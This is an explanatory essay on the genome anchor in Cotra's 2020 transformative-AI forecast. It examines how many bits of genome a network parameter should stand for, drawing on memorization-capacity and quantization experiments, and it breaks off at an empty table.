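# Converting genomic bits into neural network parameters in the genome anchor

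## The genome anchor in the 2020 report: one parameter for each byte

The genome anchor is a guess about how big a neural network would have to be to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training until the network does its task well. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) guessed that a network with effects on that scale would need about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is 750 million (7.5e8).

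A byte is eight bits, so the guess is one parameter for every eight bits of genome. Cotra gives no reason for choosing eight. One parameter per bit would have given 6 billion, and one per DNA letter 3 billion, and it isn't obvious that any of these is right. Experiments on real networks can inform the choice, because researchers can measure how much information a parameter holds or how few bits it needs. Applying those measurements requires knowing what the anchor is used to calculate and exactly which number it sets.

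### What Cotra set out to estimate

"TAI" in the title stands for transformative AI. Cotra wrote the report as a draft while working with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, and asked when an AI project could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. This means a single model that, run in many copies, would have as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimates how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, and projects when somebody could pay for it. The genome anchor is part of the computation estimate.

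Cotra counts computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind computer chips do by the trillion. Her formula is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the model running time that corresponds to one second of human thought or activity. In her example, which the research group Epoch AI repeats in its 2022 visual summary of the report, people read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is however long it takes to process three or four words. Her central value for F is about 1e16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, to allow for the state of network design in 2020.

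H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds a model must run before one training example shows whether a change to the model helped. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but it may take months for a model that must get better at picking up new skills over several months. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers values from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later research summary, tentatively concludes that horizon length can't in practice be used to estimate how much computation transformative AI needs. Horizon length is hard to measure accurately, and techniques such as curriculum learning (training on easy examples first) save computation in ways the formula leaves out.

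The remaining piece, K × P^α, is the number of training examples. P is the number of parameters, α determines how fast the number of examples needed grows with P, and K is a constant that sets the overall scale. In Part 2 of the report, Cotra worked out distributions for K and α from theory and the record of existing networks, with α centred on about 0.8. At that value, a network with ten times the parameters needs a little over six times the examples. A 2022 DeepMind paper on language models suggested α = 1, which means that examples grow in proportion to parameters. Commenters on *Training compute optimal large language models*, a LessWrong thread about that paper, at first thought this undermined the estimate, but one of them checked and found that Cotra's distribution already gave substantial probability to α = 1 and above.

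Because nobody knows P for a machine that doesn't exist, Cotra used several biological quantities as stand-ins, some for P and some for the whole training computation, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's computing speed | 1e31 | 20% |
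| Genome | Brain's computing speed, genome's size | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's computing speed | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's computing speed | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The missing 10% is for the possibility that none of them is enough. The neural network anchors are the natural comparison for the genome anchor because they use the same F but get P differently. An ordinary network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and Cotra supposes it would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. A model running at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would then have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She centres the distribution on 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in a human brain.

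The report's forecast of a better-than-even chance by around 2050 has held up poorly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the error came mostly from algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year when the report had assumed about 30%. That error affects how fast the requirement falls after 2020 and doesn't settle how to count parameters.

### Searching over genomes

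Cotra's intuition behind the genome anchor is that evolution searched the space of compact genomes that each code for the growth of a large brain, which is much smaller than the space of all possible large brains. The brain has some 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, but the genome that produces it contains only slightly more data than fits on a compact disc. If mutation and selection only ever adjusted the genome, then perhaps researchers could likewise find a design with relatively few adjustable numbers that unfolds into a network running at the scale of a brain.

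So the genome anchor leaves F at 1e16 and cuts P from 3e14 to 7.5e8, a factor of 400,000. It also uses long horizons, because evolution optimized for the ability the model is supposed to acquire, such as learning new skills from few examples, and feedback in evolution came about once a generation. Cotra therefore spreads H evenly on a logarithmic scale between about 3e7 subjective seconds (one year) and 1e9 (32 years), centred on about five years.

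She puts roughly three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side of the 7.5e8 parameters, so the range runs from under a million to 750 billion. She took this width from another part of the report, where it describes how much larger or smaller than the brain a transformative model might be, rather than deriving it from DNA. Still, correcting the centre by one order of magnitude would leave it well within the range.

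Cotra defines the anchor as including a modest adjustment for the sophistication of 2020 architectures, both to the brain's computing speed and to the genome's parameter count, but she adjusts only the computing speed, by the factor of ten in F. She says she kept the centre of the parameter count at 7.5e8 for simplicity instead of working out how to shift it. In a footnote, she names two things that a more careful accounting would need and that the report doesn't settle: how human-designed architectures compare with the genome, and what fraction of the genome concerns the relevant features of brain development.

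With these inputs the median is about 3e33 FLOP, from which we can estimate K. F × H is 1e16 × 1.6e8, and (7.5e8)^0.8 is about 1.3e7. The product is 2e31, so K has to be around 150 to reach the median. The same division on the three neural network medians gives values between about 80 and 800, presumably because the published medians are rounded and because the median of a product of wide distributions need not equal the product of their medians. Part 3 doesn't let us estimate K more precisely than somewhere in the low hundreds, but K doesn't depend on P, so its exact value doesn't affect how to convert bits into parameters.

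### A small architecture, or a limit on the expensive data

Cotra sees two ways to take the anchor, and they ask quite different things of the world.

The literal interpretation of the genome anchor is that researchers using 2020 methods could, within about two to five years of trying, design an architecture with only 7.5e8 parameters that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and does transformative work. Cotra is "quite skeptical" of this, for three reasons.

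The genome anchor has an unusually high ratio of computation to parameters. Dividing 1e16 FLOP per subjective second by 7.5e8 parameters gives about 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second, against a range of 0.1 to 1,000 for the ordinary networks the report considers. The report calls ordinary networks "agnostic" because their builders don't have to understand much about how brains work. The many parameters pick up whatever structure the task has. If a network had only one parameter for every several hundred thousand in an ordinary one, somebody would have to supply that structure by hand. This would be much closer to ordinary programming than machine learning usually is, and it would require knowledge that nobody had in 2020.

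A design with few parameters per unit of computation would need fewer training examples and so cost much less to train. If such designs worked well for language, games or image recognition, researchers would have had every incentive to use them already. They hadn't, and Cotra takes this as a sign that they would first have to work out how the genome codes for brain development and imitate it, or find an equally effective mapping without understanding the biology.

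Her last doubt is whether training could find a transformative model even if someone found a mapping from 7.5e8 numbers to brain-sized models and one of those models was transformative. Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. There is very little evidence that this would work in such a space. The path to a good model might be less direct, training might have to run much closer to its limit, or gradients might not be available at all. Any of these would probably make the number of examples needed grow faster with P than it does for ordinary networks, so the α in the formula would be wrong for the case to which the anchor applies it.

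The other interpretation of the anchor requires no exotic architecture. The network is an ordinary one with 3e14 parameters, and most of its training uses short-horizon examples that take little compute. Only some examples need to run for subjective years, which takes more compute, and the size of the genome bounds how many. Evolution fitted about a genome's worth of information over generation-long horizons, so there may be only about that much to learn at that timescale.

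Cotra doesn't put a figure on this, but her medians imply one. If an ordinary network needs K × (3e14)^0.8 examples, of which K × (7.5e8)^0.8 are long, then K cancels and about one example in 30,000 is long. Averaging five subjective years over 30,000 examples gives an effective horizon of about an hour and a half. That falls in her medium range of 17 subjective minutes to 1.7 subjective weeks, which explains why the genome anchor's median is close to that of the medium-horizon neural network anchor, even though the two are described very differently.

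Cotra finds this version more compelling but is still "somewhat skeptical on net". She argues that if either version were right, models should have shown more impressive meta-learning (learning how to learn new tasks) by 2020, and she supports this with a cost estimate for a model based on the mouse genome. She gives the anchor 10% weight mainly because it serves as a bound on long-horizon data.

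Both versions of the anchor need a rate for converting bytes to parameters. In the literal version, the rate sets the size of the network. In the other, it sets the number of multi-year examples, and P is only an intermediate step in calculating that number.

### Where 7.5e8 comes from

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, which pair up across the two strands of the double helix. Since each letter determines its partner, a base pair carries one choice among four. Two bits are enough to record a choice among four (00, 01, 10, 11). A single copy of the human genome has about 3e9 base pairs, so:

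3e9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6e9 bits

6e9 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 7.5e8 bytes

The human genome contains 750 megabytes of data. People carry two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical and the usual figure counts only one. Cotra took this figure from Wikipedia and also quotes the same calculation from a mouse genetics reference, which uses four base pairs per byte. All placental mammals, including mice, have genomes of about this size.

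She then writes that a transformative model would have about as many parameters as there are bytes in the genome. In its summary, Epoch AI directly equates the number of parameters with the number of bytes. The anchor is clearly one parameter per byte, not one per bit.

Cotra considers the information in the genome "much less conceptually fraught" than the computing speed of the brain. That seems fair for the genome's size, since nobody seriously disputes the 750 megabytes, but converting each byte to one parameter is harder to justify. A byte is a convention of computer engineering, and nothing in a cell comes in groups of eight bits. If biology has a natural group, it is the codon, three letters or six bits, which specifies one building block of a protein. One parameter per codon-sized stretch would give 1e9 parameters. If Wikipedia had stated the size of the genome in bits, Cotra would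 presumably have arrived at 6e9, which would have looked just as reasonable.

### A rule for other rates

To see what different evidence implies, it helps to write the conversion out:

P = G × f / b

G is the number of bits in the genome, 6e9. The functional fraction f is the share of the genome whose sequence matters to the organism. It can be narrowed to the share that matters to the brain, which is one of the two questions Cotra's footnote leaves open. The conversion rate b is the number of genomic bits that one parameter stands for. Cotra's count uses f = 1 and b = 8, which gives 7.5e8 parameters.

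The rule makes the large assumption that a bit of genome is as useful as a bit of network. A billion years of selection may have made the genome a far more efficient description than anything gradient descent produces, or a far less efficient one. The other half of the footnote concerns this difference, which would add another multiplier of unknown size that could raise or lower the estimate. The rule covers only the part that can be measured.

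These are the counts for some round values of b, with f held at 1. A shift of +0.30 orders of magnitude is a doubling.

| b, bits per parameter | P | Orders of magnitude from one per byte | Orders of magnitude from one per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2e10 | +1.20 | +0.30 |
| 1 | 6e9 | +0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 3e9 | +0.60 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 1.5e9 | +0.30 | −0.60 |
| 8 | 7.5e8 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 16 | 3.75e8 | −0.30 | −1.20 |
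| 32 | 1.9e8 | −0.60 | −1.51 |

Cotra's genome anchor assumes one parameter per byte, so if a parameter stands for four bits, as in the table's four-bit row, the anchor is two times too low. A reader who thinks the anchor assumes one parameter per bit will instead conclude that it is four times too high. The two readings lead to corrections in opposite directions for every rate between 1 and 8 bits per parameter. The claim that "parameters hold several bits each, therefore the genome anchor overestimates" is therefore right only above eight bits per parameter.

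The fraction f of the genome that matters complicates this, because it can only lower the parameter count. With b bits per parameter, the count differs from the report's figure of 7.5e8 by log10(8f/b) orders of magnitude. The difference is zero when f = b/8, for example when each parameter holds four bits and half the genome matters. The report's figure could therefore be about right even if both of its implicit assumptions, that each parameter holds eight bits and that the whole genome matters, are wrong.

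### Three quantities with the same name

"Bits per parameter" sounds like one thing to measure. People use the phrase for at least three.

Storage width is the number of bits used to store each parameter, such as 16, 8 or 4. It is a choice of file format, which anyone can look up or change.

Storage capacity is the most information about its training data that a network can hold per parameter, as measured by experiment. Researchers usually train a network on data with a known information content and find the point where it can't store any more. Ideally the data is random, so the network can only memorize it.

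Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a particular trained network, either exactly or to a stated accuracy. It depends on the compression method, and any method that works gives only an upper bound, because a better one might use fewer bits.

Storage width sets an upper limit on both capacity and description length. A network with n parameters of w bits each has 2^(nw) possible settings, so training can't store more than nw bits in it, and its description never has to be longer than the file itself, apart from a label for the format. The relation between capacity and description length depends on the data. If a network has memorized a million random bits, no exact description of it can be much shorter than a million bits, because anyone with the description could run the network and recover the bits, and random bits don't compress. A network trained on regular data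 may have a description far shorter than its capacity.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the parameter count depends on the way bits per parameter are measured. Suppose a network has one million parameters of 16 bits each. Suppose also that it can hold at most three million bits when trained on random data, and that after training on a real task it can be compressed to half a million bits with little loss of accuracy. The same network then has 16, 3 or 0.5 bits per parameter, depending on the measure. With f = 1, the rule gives 3.75e8, 2e9 or 1.2e10 parameters respectively. The lowest is half of Cotra's figure, and the highest is twice the one-per-bit figure.

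Storage width is the weakest basis for converting genomic bits into parameters, because saving the same network in a format twice as wide doubles the width without changing what the network does. Yet if the rate of one parameter per byte has an interpretation, it is as a storage width. It matches the file size of the genome to that of a network whose parameters take up 8 bits each. In 2020 most networks used 16 or 32 bits per parameter, and matching file sizes for those would have given counts of 3.75e8 or 1.9e8 parameters.

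The anchor's own motivation supports using storage capacity. If the size of the space that evolution searched is what matters, the comparable quantity for a network is the number of meaningfully different networks to choose from, and settings that differ only in an irrelevant last digit shouldn't add to the total. The argument for description length is that the genome is the written result of evolution's search, so its counterpart would be the written result of training. Neither argument seems decisive, and the choice depends a lot on what one thinks a genome describes.

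G is also a storage width, because writing down a base pair takes two bits whether or not the base pair does anything. Dividing G by a capacity or a description length therefore compares the genome's raw storage with the network's useful content, unless f has already removed the part of the genome that doesn't matter.

Much of the evidence about b comes from quantization and pruning. Quantization means storing each of a network's parameters in fewer bits, for example by rounding 16-bit numbers to the nearest of the sixteen values that 4 bits allow. If the network still works afterwards, the removed bits contributed little to its accuracy, and the new bit width is an upper bound on the description length per parameter at that accuracy. Pruning means setting some of a network's parameters to zero and leaving them out.

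Pruning can also cause confusion because it leaves two parameter counts, the nominal count before pruning and the surviving count after it. If a network with a million parameters keeps a tenth of them, a description of 400,000 bits comes to 0.4 bits per nominal parameter or 4 bits per surviving one, and the rule gives 1.5e10 or 1.5e9 parameters for the genome, respectively. The P in the training formula is the number of parameters that training adjusts. Pruning usually comes after training, so P should be the nominal count unless the small network can be trained from the start.

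## Experiments that measure how many bits a language model stores per parameter

Researchers can measure storage capacity more directly than the other possible conversion rates, by filling a network with data until it can store no more.

Ordinary text is unsuitable for measuring how many bits a language model stores. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. After training on an English sentence, it predicts that sentence better, partly because it has stored the sentence and partly because it has learned some English. We can't tell from the improvement how much is due to each.

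### Filling a network with random strings

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training on random sequences. Each token is drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary, so the model can't learn any pattern that generalizes within or across sequences. If a trained model predicts one of these sequences better than chance, it must have stored information about that particular sequence.

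A standard result in information theory turns "better than chance" into bits. If a model gives a sequence probability p, anyone who has the model can write the sequence down in −log2 p bits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the method with sequences of 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 2,048. Choosing one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits without any help from a model. The memorized bits are what the model saves:

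Memorized bits = 704 − (−log2 p), or zero if that is negative

If training raises the probability of each correct token to one half, the sequence takes 64 bits to write down, and the other 640 bits must be in the network. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that their models had never seen, and found less than 0.25 memorized bits per sequence in every run.

A network trained on only a few sequences memorizes all of them, so the total number of bits it stores grows with the data. Beyond some point, adding data no longer raises the total and may even lower it. The highest total is the network's capacity. In one of Tan's series, a network with 197,000 trainable parameters stored 620,000 bits when the data held 1.4 million, 620,000 again at 2.9 million, and 653,000 at 5.8 million.

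Morris and colleagues estimate that storage in GPT-style models levels off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. GPT models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. The paper covers hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but its experiments on random strings used models from the small end of that range.

They also trained the networks with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which raised capacity from about 3.5 to 3.83 bits per parameter. This supports the objection to using storage width as the conversion rate. Doubling the width would halve the genome's parameter count at that rate, but the measured increase in capacity would lower it by less than a tenth.

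One figure caption in the paper gives the capacity of a 6.86-million-parameter model as 23.9 "MB", which could mislead readers because the unit is probably megabits. That works out to 3.5 bits per parameter, consistent with the paper's own result. Reading it as megabytes would give about 28 bits per parameter, roughly eight times that result and more than a 16-bit parameter can hold.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the genome's 6e9 bits correspond to 1.7e9 parameters. This is a little more than double Cotra's 7.5e8 (0.35 orders of magnitude higher).

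The replication by Tan and colleagues found a slightly higher capacity. They took a network of 2.2 million parameters already trained on Wikipedia text and trained all of it on random sequences. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last few doublings of training time added less than the earlier ones. So 3.6 may be slightly too low a limit, but using 3.95 would only reduce the genome's equivalent size from 1.7e9 parameters to 1.5e9.

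They mainly studied what happens when most of the network is frozen. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a network whose own parameters stay fixed. On the same 2.2-million-parameter network, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. Three adapters with about 37,000 parameters each stored quite different amounts. One attached to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, stored 2.03 bits per parameter, while one attached to the layers that process each position separately stored 3.06. They also trained 190 vectors of numbers to feed in ahead of the text. These vectors had about 36,000 parameters in total and stored only 0.19 bits per parameter.

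The frozen network also affects how much an adapter stores. An adapter on a randomly initialized network stored 0.71 bits per parameter, apparently because the network's outputs were too small to produce a confident prediction. Adding one trainable number to scale the outputs raised this to 3.23.

A genome is arguably like an adapter, because it acts only through an existing cell, whose chemistry limits what a change in the sequence can do. If so, the adapter figures deserve some weight, and they give 1.8e9 to 3e9 parameters. The figure of 0.19 bits per parameter would give 3.2e10, which shows how inaccurate a count can be when the parameters have little influence on the output.

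### Counting facts in invented biographies

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measures storage using biographies of invented people, which are closer to knowledge than random noise is. Each person has a name and a set of attributes picked at random from lists of known length, and a program writes these out as short English biographies.

The lengths of the lists determine how many bits a person is worth:

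| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Gender | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but the employer determines the city, so it adds no information. The model must learn which of the 160 million possible names appear in the dataset as well. For a dataset of a million people, this adds log2(160), or about 7.3 bits per person. In total, the million biographies contain about 55 million bits of knowledge, regardless of their length.

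The count includes partial knowledge. If a model has narrowed a person's employer down to two equally likely companies, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model is credited with 7.0 of the 8.0 bits. The count covers only the tokens that state a fact. It excludes stock phrases such as "was born on", even though the network uses some of its parameters to produce them.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this count is a lower bound on the information in the parameters. The proof requires random data, because somebody could write a fixed set of biographies into the program that runs the network, and the network could then reproduce them with no parameters. The bound therefore applies to the average over many possible datasets.

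They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on datasets describing 10,000 to 10 million people. After each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models held at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model held more than 2.3. When the data came to 1.8 bits per parameter or less, the models learned practically all of it. Changing the network's depth or width made little difference, and neither did switching to the more recent LLaMA and Mistral designs or even keeping only the attention layers.

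The parameter count in these figures excludes the part of the vocabulary that the biographies never use, so GPT-2 small, which normally has 124 million parameters, counts as 88 million. This seems the right choice for measuring capacity, but dividing by a model's advertised size will give fewer bits per parameter.

At two bits per parameter, the genome converts to 3e9 parameters, 0.60 orders of magnitude above Cotra's count. A network of that size is about six times larger than the largest one in the experiment, so the extrapolation is small.

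With 100 repetitions instead of 1,000, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter, which would make the genome equivalent to 6e9 parameters. The paper calls these repetitions exposures, and their wording can vary. The generator has 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffles the order of the sentences, so the same birthday can appear 1,000 times in the training data without any biography being repeated word for word.

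### Narrower weights and unusual architectures

Allen-Zhu and Li then rounded the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8, and capacity hardly changed, even in models that were already full. An 8-bit number can't hold more than 8 bits, so these networks stored a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

A conversion rate of 0.7 bits per parameter would give 8.6e9 parameters, more than ten times Cotra's figure. That rate probably shouldn't count for much, because a 4-bit number has room for 2 bits of knowledge and the loss came from rounding a finished network with one particular software package. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a good 4-bit model may need the rounding to happen during training. *Linger and Lose* (2026) puts low-bit models through the biography test at what it calls full load, with 2.25 bits of data per parameter. Most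 parameters in its smallest format can take only three values, so each of them can hold at most 1.58 bits. It reports that some runs collapse, with the stored amount moving back and forth between low and partial levels from one evaluation to the next. For the separate question of how few bits a network needs for ordinary tasks, the quantization literature is a much better source than these tests.

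The architecture results are more useful for the genome anchor, whose literal version has about 13 million operations per parameter per subjective second. If parameters used in more operations also stored more bits, a capacity measured in an ordinary network would be the wrong conversion rate.

Looped transformers run the same layers several times, which multiplies the computation without adding parameters. The available evidence suggests that this doesn't increase the number of bits they store. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applied the biography test to such models, and *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) repeated it with layers that ran once, four times and eight times. At the same parameter count, all the models stored the same number of bits.

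Mixture-of-experts models split part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of its parameters on each token. Its capacity per parameter, counting the unused ones, was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary network after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times lower after 100. Dividing two bits per parameter by 1.3 gives about 1.54 bits, and at that capacity the genome converts to 3.9e9 parameters.

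Storage stays roughly the same from about a tenth of the usual computation per parameter to eight times as much. That range is still very far from 13 million, and nobody has built a network at that level to test.

### Why one figure is nearly twice the other

Using 2 bits per parameter instead of 3.6 raises the parameter count by only 0.26 orders of magnitude. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses stored facts to estimate the size of commercial models, treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. Still, if the gap came from the difference between raw storage and usable knowledge, it would help in choosing the figure for a genome, since a genome has to be usable.

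Perhaps storing facts takes more capacity than storing random strings because a model has to recall facts more flexibly. It only has to reproduce a random string in the order in which it saw it, but it has to produce a fact when someone asks for it, possibly in words it hasn't seen before. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether their models could do this. They trained the models further on questions and answers about half the people ("What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?") and then asked about the other half. The models could answer for nearly everything they had stored, and accuracy fell by a factor of about 1.2 only in models right at their capacity limit.

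Their own control experiment casts doubt on this explanation, at least as a complete one. In one version of the data, each person has a single fixed biography. Models trained on it memorize the biographies word for word but can answer almost no questions about them. If flexibility took up much capacity, giving it up should have raised the count towards 3.6 bits per parameter, but the count fell slightly.

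*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) measured storage without English text, using triples in the form (Paris, capital_of, France) but with random pairings. The researchers searched for the smallest network that could recall every triple. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier work had, and showed the network each fact up to 40,000 times. For their six largest datasets, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, counting every parameter. The biography models' use of parameters for English grammar, which the bit count ignores, therefore probably doesn't explain why they stored less than 3.6 bits per parameter, and more training probably wouldn't have brought them to that figure.

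Basareh and colleagues find that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grows exponentially with width. They present this as a challenge to the earlier results, and their abstract could give the impression that bits per parameter have no ceiling. But the comparison of capacity with width leaves out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In these experiments every person or place is its own token, so the table grows with the data.

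At the largest size, the network learns 49,920 facts of about 14 bits each, or about 700,000 bits in total. It has only 4,617 parameters outside the table. To store all the facts, each of those would have to hold about 150 bits, nearly five times what fits in a 32-bit number, so the table must hold most of the information. The table contains 99% of the network's parameters, and they belong in P because they are trained like the rest. When they are included, the result agrees with the one from the biographies.

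The difference is partly due to how strictly each study requires complete recall. Morris and colleagues take the highest total stored by overloaded networks, which memorize part of everything, while Basareh and colleagues require a perfect score. Tan tested an adapter on a language model with 500 million frozen parameters. The adapter stored 1.9 bits per parameter when it recovered 93% of its data, and 2.2 when it was given twice as much data and recovered 54%. That increase of about 16% is much smaller than the 80% gap to be explained.

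The remaining difference may come from how much the network stores per entry. A random string is 704 bits long, and once its first tokens identify it, the network can produce the rest. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) instead used random labels of about seven bits, one for each short input, and its small transformers stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. Finding the right entry may itself use capacity, so that many short entries need more parameters than a few long ones with the same total number of bits. However, Allen-Zhu and Li varied the length of their facts over a wide range in another dataset and still found about 2 bits per parameter. A controlled test would train the same network by the same method on both kinds of data.

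*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) tried to reproduce the figure of 2 bits per parameter for facts, using simple questions and answers, but reached about 1.6.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | P, whole genome | Orders of magnitude from 7.5e8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, longest training (Tan and colleagues) | 3.95 | 1.5e9 | +0.31 |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 1.7e9 | +0.35 |
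| Random triples (Basareh and colleagues) | 2.04 to 2.19 | 2.7e9 to 2.9e9 | +0.56 to +0.59 |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 3e9 | +0.60 |
| Simple questions (*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*) | 1.6 | 3.8e9 | +0.70 |
| Biographies, 32 experts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1.5 | 3.9e9 | +0.72 |
| Biographies, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 6e9 | +0.90 |
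| Random labels (Song and Ye) | 0.785 | 7.6e9 | +1.01 |
| Biographies, rounded to 4 bits (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.7 | 8.6e9 | +1.06 |

All of these measurements are below 8 bits per parameter, so they all raise Cotra's parameter count if the whole genome matters. The counts implied by well-trained, unrounded networks cluster between 1.5e9 and 4e9. The functional fraction of the genome would not have to be very small to cancel the increase. Cotra's 7.5e8 is right at 3.6 bits per parameter if 45% of the genome matters, and at 2 bits if a quarter does.

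### From memorized data to instructions

All of these experiments fill a network with arbitrary data. But a genome directs the growth of an organism, and the network in the genome anchor would also have to do something useful. Capacity is the most that such a network could store, and it may store much less.

Song and Ye trained networks to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus, as hours do on a clock. The modulus here is a prime number. When it is 113, half of all possible division problems make a training set of 6,328 answers, or about 43,000 bits if the answers were random. At 0.785 bits per parameter, memorizing them would take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that solved nearly all the problems, including the half they had never seen, were only slightly smaller than that.

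Yet the rule they had learned fits in a few lines of code. If we generously allow 1,000 bits for the code, the network carries about 0.02 bits of useful instruction per parameter. A genome encoded at that density would need 3e11 parameters, 2.6 orders of magnitude above Cotra's count. That figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate, because the task is a toy and a network that learns many things at once can share parameters between them. But it shows that a working network can be far below its storage limit.

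The training method also affects how much a network stores. Tan and colleagues taught the same adapter three-digit addition in two ways, either by showing it the correct answers or by reinforcement learning, in which it produced its own answers and was rewarded for the right ones. At equal accuracy, the adapter that saw the answers had stored about three times as much about its particular training examples. The researchers had also planted secret numbers in some of the training records. The adapter that saw the answers stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets, while the one trained by reinforcement learning stored none, because it rarely or never produced the secrets by chance and so got no reward for them.

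A reward that only distinguishes right from wrong conveys at most about one bit per attempt. Evolution's feedback seems closer to this than to a set of correct answers, so a network trained on similarly limited feedback might do its job with most of its capacity unused.

Distracting data can have the same effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much text about people who rarely appeared more than once, the useful knowledge stored after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography restored much of the lost knowledge, which suggests that the model had spare capacity that training had not used.

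Structure in the data lets a network answer correctly without storing each answer. Basareh and colleagues found that when some triples followed from others, as a grandmother follows from a mother and her parent, a narrower network could learn the whole set. Morris and colleagues report that models memorize until they reach capacity, and then store less about individual examples as they start to generalize. In Song and Ye's division problems, the smaller networks generalized straight away even when they could have memorized the whole training set, so a network doesn't have to reach capacity before it learns a rule.

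If useful networks store fewer bits per parameter than their capacity, dividing the genome's bits by that capacity gives too few parameters. In that case, 1.7e9 or 3e9 parameters would be a minimum for a genome in which every bit matters.

The network's shortfall may not need correcting, depending on why one believes the anchor. If the aim is to match the size of the space that evolution searched, capacity is the right rate without correction. Nearly all possible genomes are useless, as are nearly all the forms a network can take, so it doesn't matter that the chosen network could have held more. The correction matters if the aim is to estimate how large a network must be to hold the genome's instructions in working form.

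## Quantization: networks that work with four bits per parameter or fewer

Experiments with random strings and invented biographies measure the most information a network can store. Quantization gives some evidence about networks that do useful work. Researchers take a network that writes text or answers questions, store its parameters in fewer bits, and measure how much worse it performs.

If a network with a billion 16-bit parameters performs just as well after they are rounded to 4 bits each, then 4 billion bits are enough to specify a network that does the job. At 4 bits per parameter, the genome's 6e9 bits would be enough to specify a network of 1.5e9 parameters, twice Cotra's count.

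A better method might work with three bits per parameter. The genome has a fixed number of bits, so using fewer per parameter gives more parameters. This makes 1.5e9 a lower limit on the parameter count, as long as the whole genome matters.

### What a narrow parameter costs to store

A "four-bit" parameter usually takes slightly more than four bits. Parameters in different parts of a network differ in magnitude, so one set of permitted values doesn't suit them all. Quantization software therefore splits them into blocks and multiplies the rounded values in each block by a stored scale factor. If each rounded value takes n bits, each scale factor takes m bits, and each block holds B parameters, the average is n + m/B bits per parameter. With a 16-bit scale factor for every 32 four-bit parameters, the average is 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits, and the genome converts to 1.33e9 parameters instead of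 1.5e9. With blocks of 64, it is 4.25 bits and 1.41e9 parameters.

Some networks use ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1 and so hold at most 1.58 bits each. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) measured how much storage 29 such models use in practice. The usual layout packs five weights into a byte, or 1.6 bits per weight, but this rises to 1.625 because the preferred block sizes aren't divisible by five. Zero is the most common value, making up as much as 51.5% of a model's weights. The paper's layout uses one bit to mark whether a weight is zero and adds a sign bit only if it isn't. This reduces the model with the most zeros to 1.485 bits per weight, or 1.61 including its scaling factors.

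Either way a ternary parameter costs about 1.6 bits, so these details matter much less than the choice of width:

| Format | Bits per parameter | P, whole genome | Orders of magnitude from 7.5e8 |
|---|---|---|---|
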